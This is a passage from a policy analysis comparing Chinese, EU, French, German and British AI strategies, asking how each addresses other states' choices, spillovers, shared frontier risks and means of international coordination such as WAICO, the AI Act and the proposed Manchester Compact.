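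The domestic plans mostly cover AI failures inside China. The AI Plus opinions list opaque models, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and biased algorithms. The Five-Year Plan calls for monitoring, early warnings, emergency response and research on interpretability. Only the global cooperation section of the AI Plus opinions treats risk as an international matter, saying that countries should "jointly assess and actively respond to AI application risks". The phrase "application risks" fits failures in deployed products, such as a faulty medical chatbot, better than a laboratory losing control of a frontier model.

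### What China offers other governments

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. Within days, China sent it to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries" and warns of "unpredictable risks".

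The initiative also demanded "equal rights" for all countries to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, according to *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Beijing opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The state-run Global Times reported that the initiative also called for testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk.

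Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, a few days after the White House released its own plan (American National Standards Institute, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). Most of its 13 points concern development: infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, official English text, 2025). Four of its proposals could reduce shared risks from frontier AI, but each lacks the details it would need to work.

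| Proposal | What it could do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **A system for testing and evaluating risks** | Reveal a dangerous capability before release | Which models to test, for what, and which result should stop a release |
| **Sharing information on safety risks and threats** | Warn other countries about an accident | Who must report, to whom and how soon |
| **Emergency response** | Limit damage that crosses borders | Who would take charge |
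| **Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments** | Let one country rely on another's tests | Which tests count, and who may examine the models |

Mutual recognition is the most promising of the four. If Brazil accepted Chinese tests of Chinese models and China accepted Brazilian tests in return, neither would have to repeat the other's work, but both would first need to agree on what a good test is and how to detect a careless one. This would give them a practical reason to develop common standards. However, the Action Plan presents these platforms as a way for leading AI countries to support developing ones, not as a channel between China and the United States.

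The Action Plan doesn't mention AI-assisted biological weapons or the possibility of a laboratory losing control of a model. It proposes no inspections and no limits on any country's frontier AI. Most of its points begin with "we need to" or "we encourage", much like the vague pledge that failed the fifth question.

Both the AI Plus opinions and the Action Plan support the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. The Action Plan backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and says they should support "meaningful discussions". The panel could help governments agree on what the dangers are, but China did not propose giving either body the power to check what laboratories do.

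Both texts also call AI an "international public good". That is roughly true of a model with open weights, but not of computing power, since two laboratories can't fully use the same chip at once. Open weights also carry a risk across borders, because a developer can't take them back after discovering a danger. The Action Plan calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and supports openness only for "non-sensitive" technology. It doesn't define "non-sensitive" or address whether some models might be too dangerous to publish.

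### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete proposal, made the day it published the Action Plan, is a new international body called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Five-Year Plan then made setting up WAICO a national goal. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the government was still preparing for it in June.

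Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

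In November the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement. According to a Foreign Ministry briefing relayed by Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, the organization had 38 founding members. The source is a personal blog, but its total is close to the 37 signatures from July, and China itself may account for the difference. The ministry's spokesperson said that China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement and would work to get the organization running. This suggests that other members had yet to ratify the agreement and that the organization had not begun its main work.

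Under its founding agreement, WAICO should guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are narrower: harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Chinese spokesperson described its focus as practical cooperation and helping developing countries build their AI capabilities.

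These functions do not include testing frontier models or investigating accidents, though members could add such tasks later. The membership is also a limit, because of the members named in these accounts, only China has a laboratory that builds the world's most capable models. If they agreed on a frontier safety rule, only Chinese laboratories would have to change much.

### The five questions for each set of texts

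| Do the texts cover... | Domestic plans | Texts for foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Other states' choices?** | Barely. Rivals mostly appear as a source of competition or pressure. | In part. Governments can cooperate or form "exclusive groups", but the texts don't say why they would choose either. |
| **2. Their reactions?** | No. China prepares to counter sanctions, without a forecast of what its rivals would do next. | No. |
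| **3. Spillovers?** | Yes, for foreign controls that hurt China and for the benefits of Chinese AI abroad. | Mostly benefits, and little on the harm that Chinese models could do abroad. |
| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | Briefly, as "common problems" or "application risks". | In general terms, without describing a specific frontier danger. |
| **5. Means of coordination?** | Support for the UN and WAICO, but no safety commitment to a named country. | Several mechanisms, without deadlines, conditions or verification. |

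The domestic and foreign texts overlap more than their tone suggests. The AI Plus opinions, for example, contain a section on global cooperation that reads much like the Action Plan. The texts differ partly because officials who receive a five-year plan need tasks and targets, while diplomats want language that other governments can sign. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney treats AI Plus and the Action Plan as parts of one strategy that goes back to 2017, with signals for audiences at home and abroad.

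### Evidence of concern about shared risks

China's motives affect whether restraint by other governments is likely to be returned. If Beijing fears a shared disaster more than it wants a lead, it may prefer mutual restraint to winning, as in a stag hunt, and reassurance that its rivals will also hold back could work. If it mainly wants other countries to slow down or depend on its technology, their restraint could help it get ahead.

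The 2017 plan is some of the best evidence that China's concern about safety is more than diplomacy. The State Council wrote the plan mainly for its own officials, and listed safety supervision in it as a common international problem. The plan also came years before frontier AI became a major subject of diplomacy, so its drafters had less to gain from appearing responsible than they would today.

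China's domestic plans also include some of the same safety measures that it recommends to other countries. The Action Plan calls for risk testing, information sharing and emergency response, and the Five-Year Plan directs Chinese officials to develop security assessments, early warnings and emergency response at home. China would have little reason to require these measures of its own companies if it used safety only to slow down its rivals.

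But they may serve a different purpose. A translator's note in CSET's version of the AI Plus opinions explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm. The Five-Year Plan puts political security, including the security of state power and ideology, at the top of its national security agenda. An AI early-warning system could therefore look for dangerous models, political dissent or both. When China offers to cooperate on *anquan*, other governments need to ask which of these it means.

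Some prominent people outside the Chinese government have welcomed this kind of cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported an international consortium on AI risks. We can infer little from their support about why Beijing proposed such cooperation.

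### Evidence of competition for influence

Other observers think China is trying to set the rules for AI. The American business publication PYMNTS described WAICO as a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over emerging technologies (*29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The American National Standards Institute likewise saw the Action Plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global governance as technological competition intensified.

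China's plans support this reading. The 2017 plan encourages Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, and to use standards to promote their AI products abroad. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to promote the use of Chinese standards in Belt and Road countries and to propose AI rules. Standards can bring lasting business. If a country's hospitals build their records around a Chinese technical standard, Chinese suppliers can sell them compatible AI systems, while American suppliers have to adapt theirs or stay out. The White House made a similar argument in its plan.

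China would also benefit directly from some of the principles it recommends. The Action Plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and few countries would gain more than China if the United States removed its chip controls. But China appears to exempt some of its own barriers from this principle. The Five-Year Plan promises to improve China's export control system, and Beijing had already banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

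Creating WAICO also appears to conflict with China's promise to make the UN the main channel. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the organization as an effort to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Still, China will have more influence in an organization it founded and hosts than in the UN, where the United States and its allies also have seats.

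Developing countries are central to this competition, and China has offered them practical help. Xi promised them a total of 5,000 AI training places over five years. A plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and other departments adds measures on data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Countries that can't afford their own data centers may find this help a better reason to join than the safety passages.

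Joining WAICO doesn't prove loyalty to Beijing. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam also have close economic ties with the United States. A government may join to get training and computing power and still buy American models, which would fit the finding that many middle powers are "joining everything".

A government that both feared a catastrophic accident and wanted to write the rules could have produced all of these documents. Most of China's offers require it to give up little, so they would make sense with either motive. China would reveal more about its motives by offering something that a government interested only in influence would refuse, such as letting foreign experts test Chinese frontier models before release, or accepting inspected limits on training if the United States did the same. WAICO is a poor place to negotiate such an agreement while the United States stays outside it. Direct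 talks, such as those during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, are better suited to it.

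## The European Union and its member states

In the European Union, each member state can write its own AI strategy, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts plans for all 27. The Commission recognizes that European countries waste money and get in each other's way when they act alone, but it seldom applies the same reasoning to countries outside Europe. Its plans, and the latest French and German ones, treat the United States and China mainly as countries to catch up with or depend on less. The EU has more influence over foreign developers through a law, the AI Act, than through these plans.

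### One plan for 27 countries

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) encouraged every member state to adopt a national AI strategy, or add AI to a broader one, by mid-2019. It left the form, contents and governance to each government. Bucher and colleagues describe the request as a requirement. According to the Commission, five members already had a strategy with its own budget. Eight had no strategy when Bucher and colleagues collected their documents, the newest of which dates from February 2020.

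The Commission was worried that European investment in AI was "low and fragmented" compared with investment in the United States and China. If 27 governments each buy a small supercomputer, none may be able to train a large model, though together they could afford a machine that can. But each government would like the machine on its own territory and is tempted to let its neighbors pay. The plan treated this as a collective-action problem. It included a joint target of at least €20 billion in public and private investment over 2018-2020, yearly checks against common benchmarks, and a search for AI systems that governments could buy together.

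The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) takes this pooling much further. By then, the EU had chosen 13 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with data, training and support for companies. They involve 17 member states and two partner countries outside the EU, and countries without a factory can open an "antenna" with remote access to one. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, compared with at most 25,000 in the existing supercomputers. It hopes to raise €20 billion for this infrastructure.

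Without a shared law, a company might have to satisfy 27 sets of requirements, and a government could attract business by setting the weakest ones. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the whole EU one set of rules.

These measures can work because the EU can change its members' incentives by funding joint projects and passing laws that bind them all. Individual members still want AI infrastructure on their own territory. France's plan has a chapter on attracting it. Germany wants to raise its data center capacity from three to six gigawatts, according to a minister's speech published by the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026).

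### The same reasoning outside Europe

In 2018 the European Commission wanted the EU to "speak with one voice" on AI, and asked members to coordinate their separate talks with other countries. It planned to promote European ethics guidelines abroad and to hold a ministerial meeting in 2019 to build a global consensus on ethics. Some members proposed an intergovernmental process modeled on the UN's climate panel. The Commission offered dialogue to countries "willing to share the same values", but agreements on frontier AI may be most needed with countries that do not share them.

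The 2025 plan covers international engagement in one paragraph of its conclusion. The stated aim is to "strengthen the EU's position and influence in AI", and the EU would work with "like-minded partners" on trustworthy AI. The plan does not offer any steps that Europe would take if other powers took them too. The Commission could make such an offer even though it can't fine foreign governments or pass laws for them.

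The table applies the five questions to the Commission's, French and German plans. For France and Germany, the answers cover the plans' main aims and politicians' public statements, not every measure.

| Does the plan cover... | AI Continent Action Plan | France and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Other states' choices?** | Barely. It alludes to American chip restrictions, but mostly uses the United States and China as benchmarks. | In part. France's prime minister warns against depending on partners' decisions. |
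| **2. Their reactions?** | No. | The main aims include no forecast of them. |
| **3. Spillovers?** | Yes, for dependence on foreign infrastructure, but not for harm that European AI could do abroad. | Yes, for dependence on foreign technology. |
| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | No. It expects much more capable AI but describes no danger from it. | Not among the main aims, though France has a separate institute for AI evaluation and security. |
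| **5. Means of coordination?** | Detailed inside Europe, vague outside it. | France hosted a global AI summit in 2025. Germany's main aims are national. |

The European Commission pays most attention to other countries when it writes about suppliers. It says that Europe lags behind the United States and China in data centers and relies heavily on infrastructure that other regions control, which could threaten its economic security. It also says that "the latest geopolitical developments" show the need for secure supply chains. A footnote to this phrase cites a January 2025 statement in which two commissioners objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which would have given only ten of the 27 member states largely unrestricted access to American AI chips.

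The Commission therefore knew that a US decision could divide the European market. Yet it planned five gigafactories that would need more than 500,000 advanced processors in total, and American companies design most of the best processors. The plan supports European chip design as a long-term solution but doesn't cover what the EU would do if the United States restricted sales again in the meantime.

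It also leaves out how the United States might respond to European self-reliance. The Commission wants public buyers to favor European suppliers in critical technologies. Washington could retaliate with tariffs or make American chips easier to buy so that Europe has less reason to develop its own. Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended chip sales to China on similar grounds.

The Commission expects the next frontier AI models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities". It gives this as a reason to build gigafactories, and writes that "the global race for leadership in AI is far from over". It does not consider that a laboratory in Europe or elsewhere might lose control of such a model.

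### France: partners who might change their minds

France is in the third phase of its national AI strategy. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office, the first phase (2018-2022) mainly strengthened research, and the second aimed to spread AI through the economy. President Macron announced the third in February 2025, at the AI summit France hosted in Paris.

The government had published its plan, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making France an AI power"), a few days earlier (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025). It covers attracting data centers and talent, using AI in public services, and giving the state the means to master the technology. Foreign governments read such documents. For example, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), translated the whole plan into Japanese.

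About sixty countries signed the summit's final declaration, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. This declaration is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, a speaker welcomed the signatures and, in the same speech, called the AI race "launched" and asked how France and Europe could play a leading role in it.

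Since then, the government has put more emphasis on independence. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). He said France could not accept "new strategic dependencies" in digital technology, and he wanted to keep strategic sectors from depending on certain partners' decisions. France's domestic intelligence service was replacing the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) reports that the state also barred its employees from using tools such as ChatGPT and gave them a French model.

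Four days before Lecornu's announcement, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Whether or not this influenced him, it showed that a government can suddenly take away a model that people in other countries rely on.

In his warning, Lecornu treats foreign governments as decision-makers, whereas an earlier line in the French strategy, quoted by Bucher and colleagues, only ranks France among the top four countries for AI publications. But he addresses these governments' choices and not their reactions, since he doesn't say how replacing American suppliers might change what the US government does.

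France's independence also has limits. The headline of Euronews' *la France trace sa propre voie avec l'aide de Nvidia* (2026) describes the country as charting its own course between the United States and China with help from Nvidia, an American chip designer.

### Germany: a closing window

Germany presented its new plan, "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", at a government summit in Berlin in November 2026. The plan aims to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and narrow the gap with the United States and China, according to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Hesse's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026) reports that it has 18 key measures and measurable targets. According to Menzel's *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (2026), the plan mainly covers computing power, capable models and wider use of AI.

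The German government expects the next year and a half to determine whether Germany keeps up, according to dpa-AFX's *Zeitfenster schließt sich bald* ("Window closes soon", 2026). But the size of the gap in 2030 will also depend on how much progress the United States and China make. If both speed up, Germany could carry out all 18 measures and still fall further behind.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, treats dependence as the main issue. In a speech on data centers, *zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), he asked who would compute and shape AI and who would merely use it. His question concerns Germany's position relative to other countries more than how those countries behave.

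The plan's critics think it is inward-looking in another way. In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie calls it more a report than a real strategy, under a heading that describes the federal ministries as talking to themselves. The group also notes that the 2030 target falls a year after the current parliamentary term ends, so another government may have to answer for missing it.

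### How strategies use the fear of falling behind

The warning about a closing window follows an older European pattern. Bucher and colleagues analyzed 22 strategies, totaling 1,068 pages, from 21 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They drew their main findings from these texts. To understand the documents and check their interpretations, they also spent six months observing three drafting committees and held three interviews with advisers.

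They found three narratives:

- **AI should serve society's values.** The texts describe good AI as fair, transparent and helpful to people. In the German strategy, for example, machines ease workers' burdens so that people can concentrate on empathy and creativity.
- **AI belongs to the nation and to daily life.** The Czech strategy points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot", and the German one promotes "AI made in Germany". Others compare AI to familiar things such as phone assistants or the steam engine.
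- **The country must act now.** The texts pair frightening futures with hopeful ones to create urgency, then give responsibilities to companies, teachers, officials and others.

The fear in the third narrative is partly about AI itself, such as mass unemployment or biased hiring tools, and partly about other countries getting ahead. The Czech strategy warned that in a "global race for technological dominance" the country and Europe could lose up to half of the added value, especially in the car industry. Denmark's strategy expressed concern that the country trailed Finland, Norway and Sweden, its closest partners, in private investment.

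One adviser told the researchers that one country's rhetoric was about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution, while another's was about becoming a regional hub. Drafters also wanted to calm public anxiety, so they had to create urgency without causing panic. In their published remarks, the advisers discuss domestic audiences and ambitions but not how another government might respond.

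Many of the strategies describe AI as a tide or race that countries can only adapt to, which Bucher and colleagues call a "comply or perish" tone. A government that sees foreign progress this way has little reason to ask whether its own policy could speed up or slow down that progress. Bucher and colleagues also suggest that so many strategies sound alike because officials risk less criticism by repeating a standard story than by writing something specific to their country. If so, officials also take a risk when they forecast how a named government will react, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

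A computer analysis of the wording supports part of this account. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but nearly all the documents contained some negative ones. Austria's and Iceland's documents had especially high shares of negative sentences, while Germany's was comparatively neutral. The software measured the tone of words, so its results don't distinguish fear of foreign rivals from fear of faulty algorithms.

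The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It does not show what drafters intended, how readers felt or whether the warnings led to more investment. The team relied on online translation for four countries' texts and chose not to focus on national differences. All the strategies predate ChatGPT and the later race to build frontier models.

The Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026), a discussion draft for Austria's next strategy, still pairs fear with hope. It opens by saying that the country is at a tipping point and warns that those who miss necessary changes risk new dependencies. It then lists Austria's strengths, including Vienna's potential as a place for European and global cooperation.

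### The AI Act's reach abroad

The AI Act deals with effects that begin abroad more directly than any of these plans do. It applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a developer in California or Hangzhou has the same basic duties as one in Paris. Developers outside the EU generally also have to appoint a representative inside it.

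The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause widespread harm to the EU's market, public health, security or society. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

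A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model and the risk of its use for manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

The EU AI Act aims to protect the EU, but it covers harms that spill over into Europe from abroad and several frontier AI risks that countries share. People elsewhere may benefit too. For example, if a company sells the same model everywhere, a fix it makes for European regulators also protects users in Brazil.

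A company could respond to the EU's AI Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Europeans would then lose the product but still face some of the danger, because criminals elsewhere could use it to attack European hospitals. The Act also does little about a model that a foreign laboratory uses only internally. If the laboratory loses control of the model before offering it in Europe, the harm may reach Europe before the law applies. The Act exempts models that governments use solely for military purposes.

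Lawmakers have delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the start from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for models with systemic risk were not delayed and began in August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine these models' developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

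The EU's AI Office supervises frontier models itself, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Some governments have been slow to appoint these authorities. Germany's cabinet adopted its law on this in February 2026, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), six months after the EU's deadline. Such delays do not hold up the rules for frontier models.

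Competition with the United States also affects how governments talk about the Act. In *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, a speech presenting the German law to parliament in March, Wildberger (2026) described a Munich founder whose first customer was American because the US legal framework was quicker. "That must not happen to us," he said. In this example, he uses American law as a benchmark without mentioning how Washington might respond if Europe loosened its own rules. If each side keeps relaxing its rules to attract the same companies, both could end up with weaker safeguards and no advantage.

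## The United Kingdom: a safety summit and a growth plan

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on frontier AI safety, where the United States and China both endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm. Fourteen months later the government adopted an economic plan for AI that describes no such danger, partly because it had already given frontier risk to a specialist body, the AI Safety Institute, and partly because ministers had made growth a higher priority. A prime minister did not make shared risk a central theme of AI policy again until late 2026.

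### The 2021 strategy

The *National AI Strategy* (2021) from DCMS, then the ministry for digital policy, was a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". The Office for AI, which was responsible for AI policy across government, published it. Its aims were to invest in research and skills, spread AI through the economy and write rules that would protect the public without discouraging innovation.

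Other countries appear in the document mostly as benchmarks. Britain, for example, ranked third in the world for private investment in AI companies, behind the United States and China. The drafters expected "huge global competition" for people, data, computing power and finance, but didn't forecast how competitors would respond to British measures.

The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy says near the end that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and what it would mean for Britain and the world. Non-aligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what people want. The strategy was mainly about growth and was published more than a year before ChatGPT.

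The measures that followed were domestic. The Office for AI would coordinate work on long-term risks across government, and officials would consult defense experts and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. Abroad, the government promised to promote shared values and technical standards, and to "prevent divergence and friction between partners" over rules such as the EU's proposed AI Act. It noted that transnational challenges "demand greater collective action", but proposed none on non-aligned AI. In *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. Such a signal is easy to send, so it is weak evidence of what the government was prepared to do.

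### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government convened the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Because they all had to accept the wording, the declaration doesn't reflect British priorities alone. But Britain chose the summit's subject and brought both the United States and China to the summit.

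The signers warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were concerned about people misusing AI, especially for cyberattacks and in biotechnology, and about systems escaping human control. They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that countries could best address them together.

The signatories were much vaguer about what to do. They agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which left each government free to choose its own approach. They also supported a research network and planned to meet again in 2024. None of them promised to test a particular model, report an accident or hold back a release. Knowing that a rival also fears disaster helps in a stag hunt, but a government that intended to race could also have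 signed this text.

Two results of the summit were more concrete. The government told Parliament that it had launched the AI Safety Institute to test models and study safety "in partnership with countries around the world". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would lead an international report on what frontier models could do and how dangerous they were.

### The 2025 growth plan

After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned a plan that month from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a public research agency. Kyle described the assignment in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford knew about frontier risk because he had been the previous prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, but this time the government asked him about opportunities.

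The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on January 13, 2025. In the foreword, Kyle, who headed the department, warned that Britain "risks falling behind the advances in Artificial Intelligence made in the USA and China". Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations.

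Clifford assumed that most advanced economies would soon take many of the same steps, and concluded that Britain would have to go further. But he didn't ask whether those countries would then go further too, which could leave every country spending more with none of them ahead.

He also recognized that decisions about AI made abroad could affect Britain. He wrote that whoever decides how AI systems work, "including their approach to safety", will have "huge influence over our lives". He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to support frontier companies in return for economic benefits and influence over their governance. That could help with a laboratory in London, but it would give Britain little say over a model from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Britain would need an agreement with the American or Chinese government to influence those models, and the plan doesn't propose one.

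Clifford called for protection from "the most significant risks presented by AI" without describing any that threaten several countries at once. His plan contains nothing like the 2021 sentence on non-aligned AI. He judged that the risks of investing and preparing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite".

Clifford left frontier risk mostly to the AI Safety Institute. In Recommendation 23, he advised the government to "support and grow" it so that it could expand its research on testing, safety and society's resilience. He noted that it was the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release, and he called its success "a significant and growing source of international influence for the UK". He also urged ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models. But he didn't explain what should happen if the institute found a dangerous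 model at a company that UK Sovereign AI wanted to support.

### The refusal in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. China signed it, according to Law Gazette. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

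The United States had also refused to sign, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied any connection between the two decisions. In July a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

If those reasons were sincere, the British and American governments objected to opposite things. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against an overly cautious approach to regulation, while British officials wanted a text that dealt more directly with security. The British objection about security is plausible, because the Paris declaration called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophe. The complaint about practical clarity is harder to accept, because the Bletchley Declaration was hardly more practical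 and Britain, though under a different government, had been proud of it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

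Three days after the Paris refusal, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would set up a team on criminal misuse. AI Now, an American research group, saw the change as a turn toward defense and national security.

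The new remit excluded some social harms but kept frontier risk. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle said the institute would test models "wherever they come from". Citing Bengio's report, he added that risks could come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The government's stated plans for international cooperation became narrower. In 2023 it had promised partnership with countries around the world, but now the institute would share its research "with our allies". Those allies don't include China, which builds some of the models that Britain most needs to understand.

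Six weeks after Clifford's plan came out, Kyle also described to Parliament the prosperity it was meant to bring and said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks" of AI (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The plan itself had not linked prosperity to mitigating those risks.

### The announcements of autumn 2026

By early December 2026 the government had not published a new national AI strategy. On November 30, Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, was still urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to make AI central to a coming ten-year plan (Kendall 2026, *Prepare or decline*). The closest thing to a new strategy is a set of announcements from that autumn.

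The economic part is HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24. Like Clifford, the Treasury wants stronger British AI companies and less dependence on other countries. But it also gives the AI Security Institute another £120 million, twice what it adds to a fund that invests in those companies, and puts £165 million into defenses against biological threats. It justifies this spending mainly on the grounds of Britain's own resilience and investor confidence.

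Ministers were more direct about other countries. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island" and that no country could deal with the problem alone. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider legal protections against loss of control and ways to report near misses. It also promised to support AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

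On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day he warned of AI systems that could "build themselves without human control" and called for an international agreement (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain had signed the new Paris Declaration earlier in November.

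Burnham didn't say what Britain would do if the United States or China rejected the compact, or what it would offer them to join. The table compares his and his ministers' announcements with the earlier texts.

| Does the text cover... | 2021 strategy | Bletchley Declaration | 2025 plan | Autumn 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Other states' choices?** | Barely. Mostly rankings. | Barely. Governments may choose different policies. | In part. Others will probably invest too. | Barely. Countries should agree on safeguards. |
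| **2. Their reactions?** | No. | No. | No. | No. |
| **3. Spillovers?** | Yes, for hostile uses of AI from abroad. | Yes. Many risks are international. | In part. Safety decisions made abroad affect Britain. | Yes, for openly distributed models. |
| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | Yes, non-aligned AI. | Yes, misuse and loss of control. | No. | Yes, AI that improves itself. |
| **5. Means of coordination?** | Shared values and standards. | Joint research and further summits. | Shared computing, but no safety commitment. | A proposed compact, common standards and help with testing. |

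### A change of priority or a division of labor

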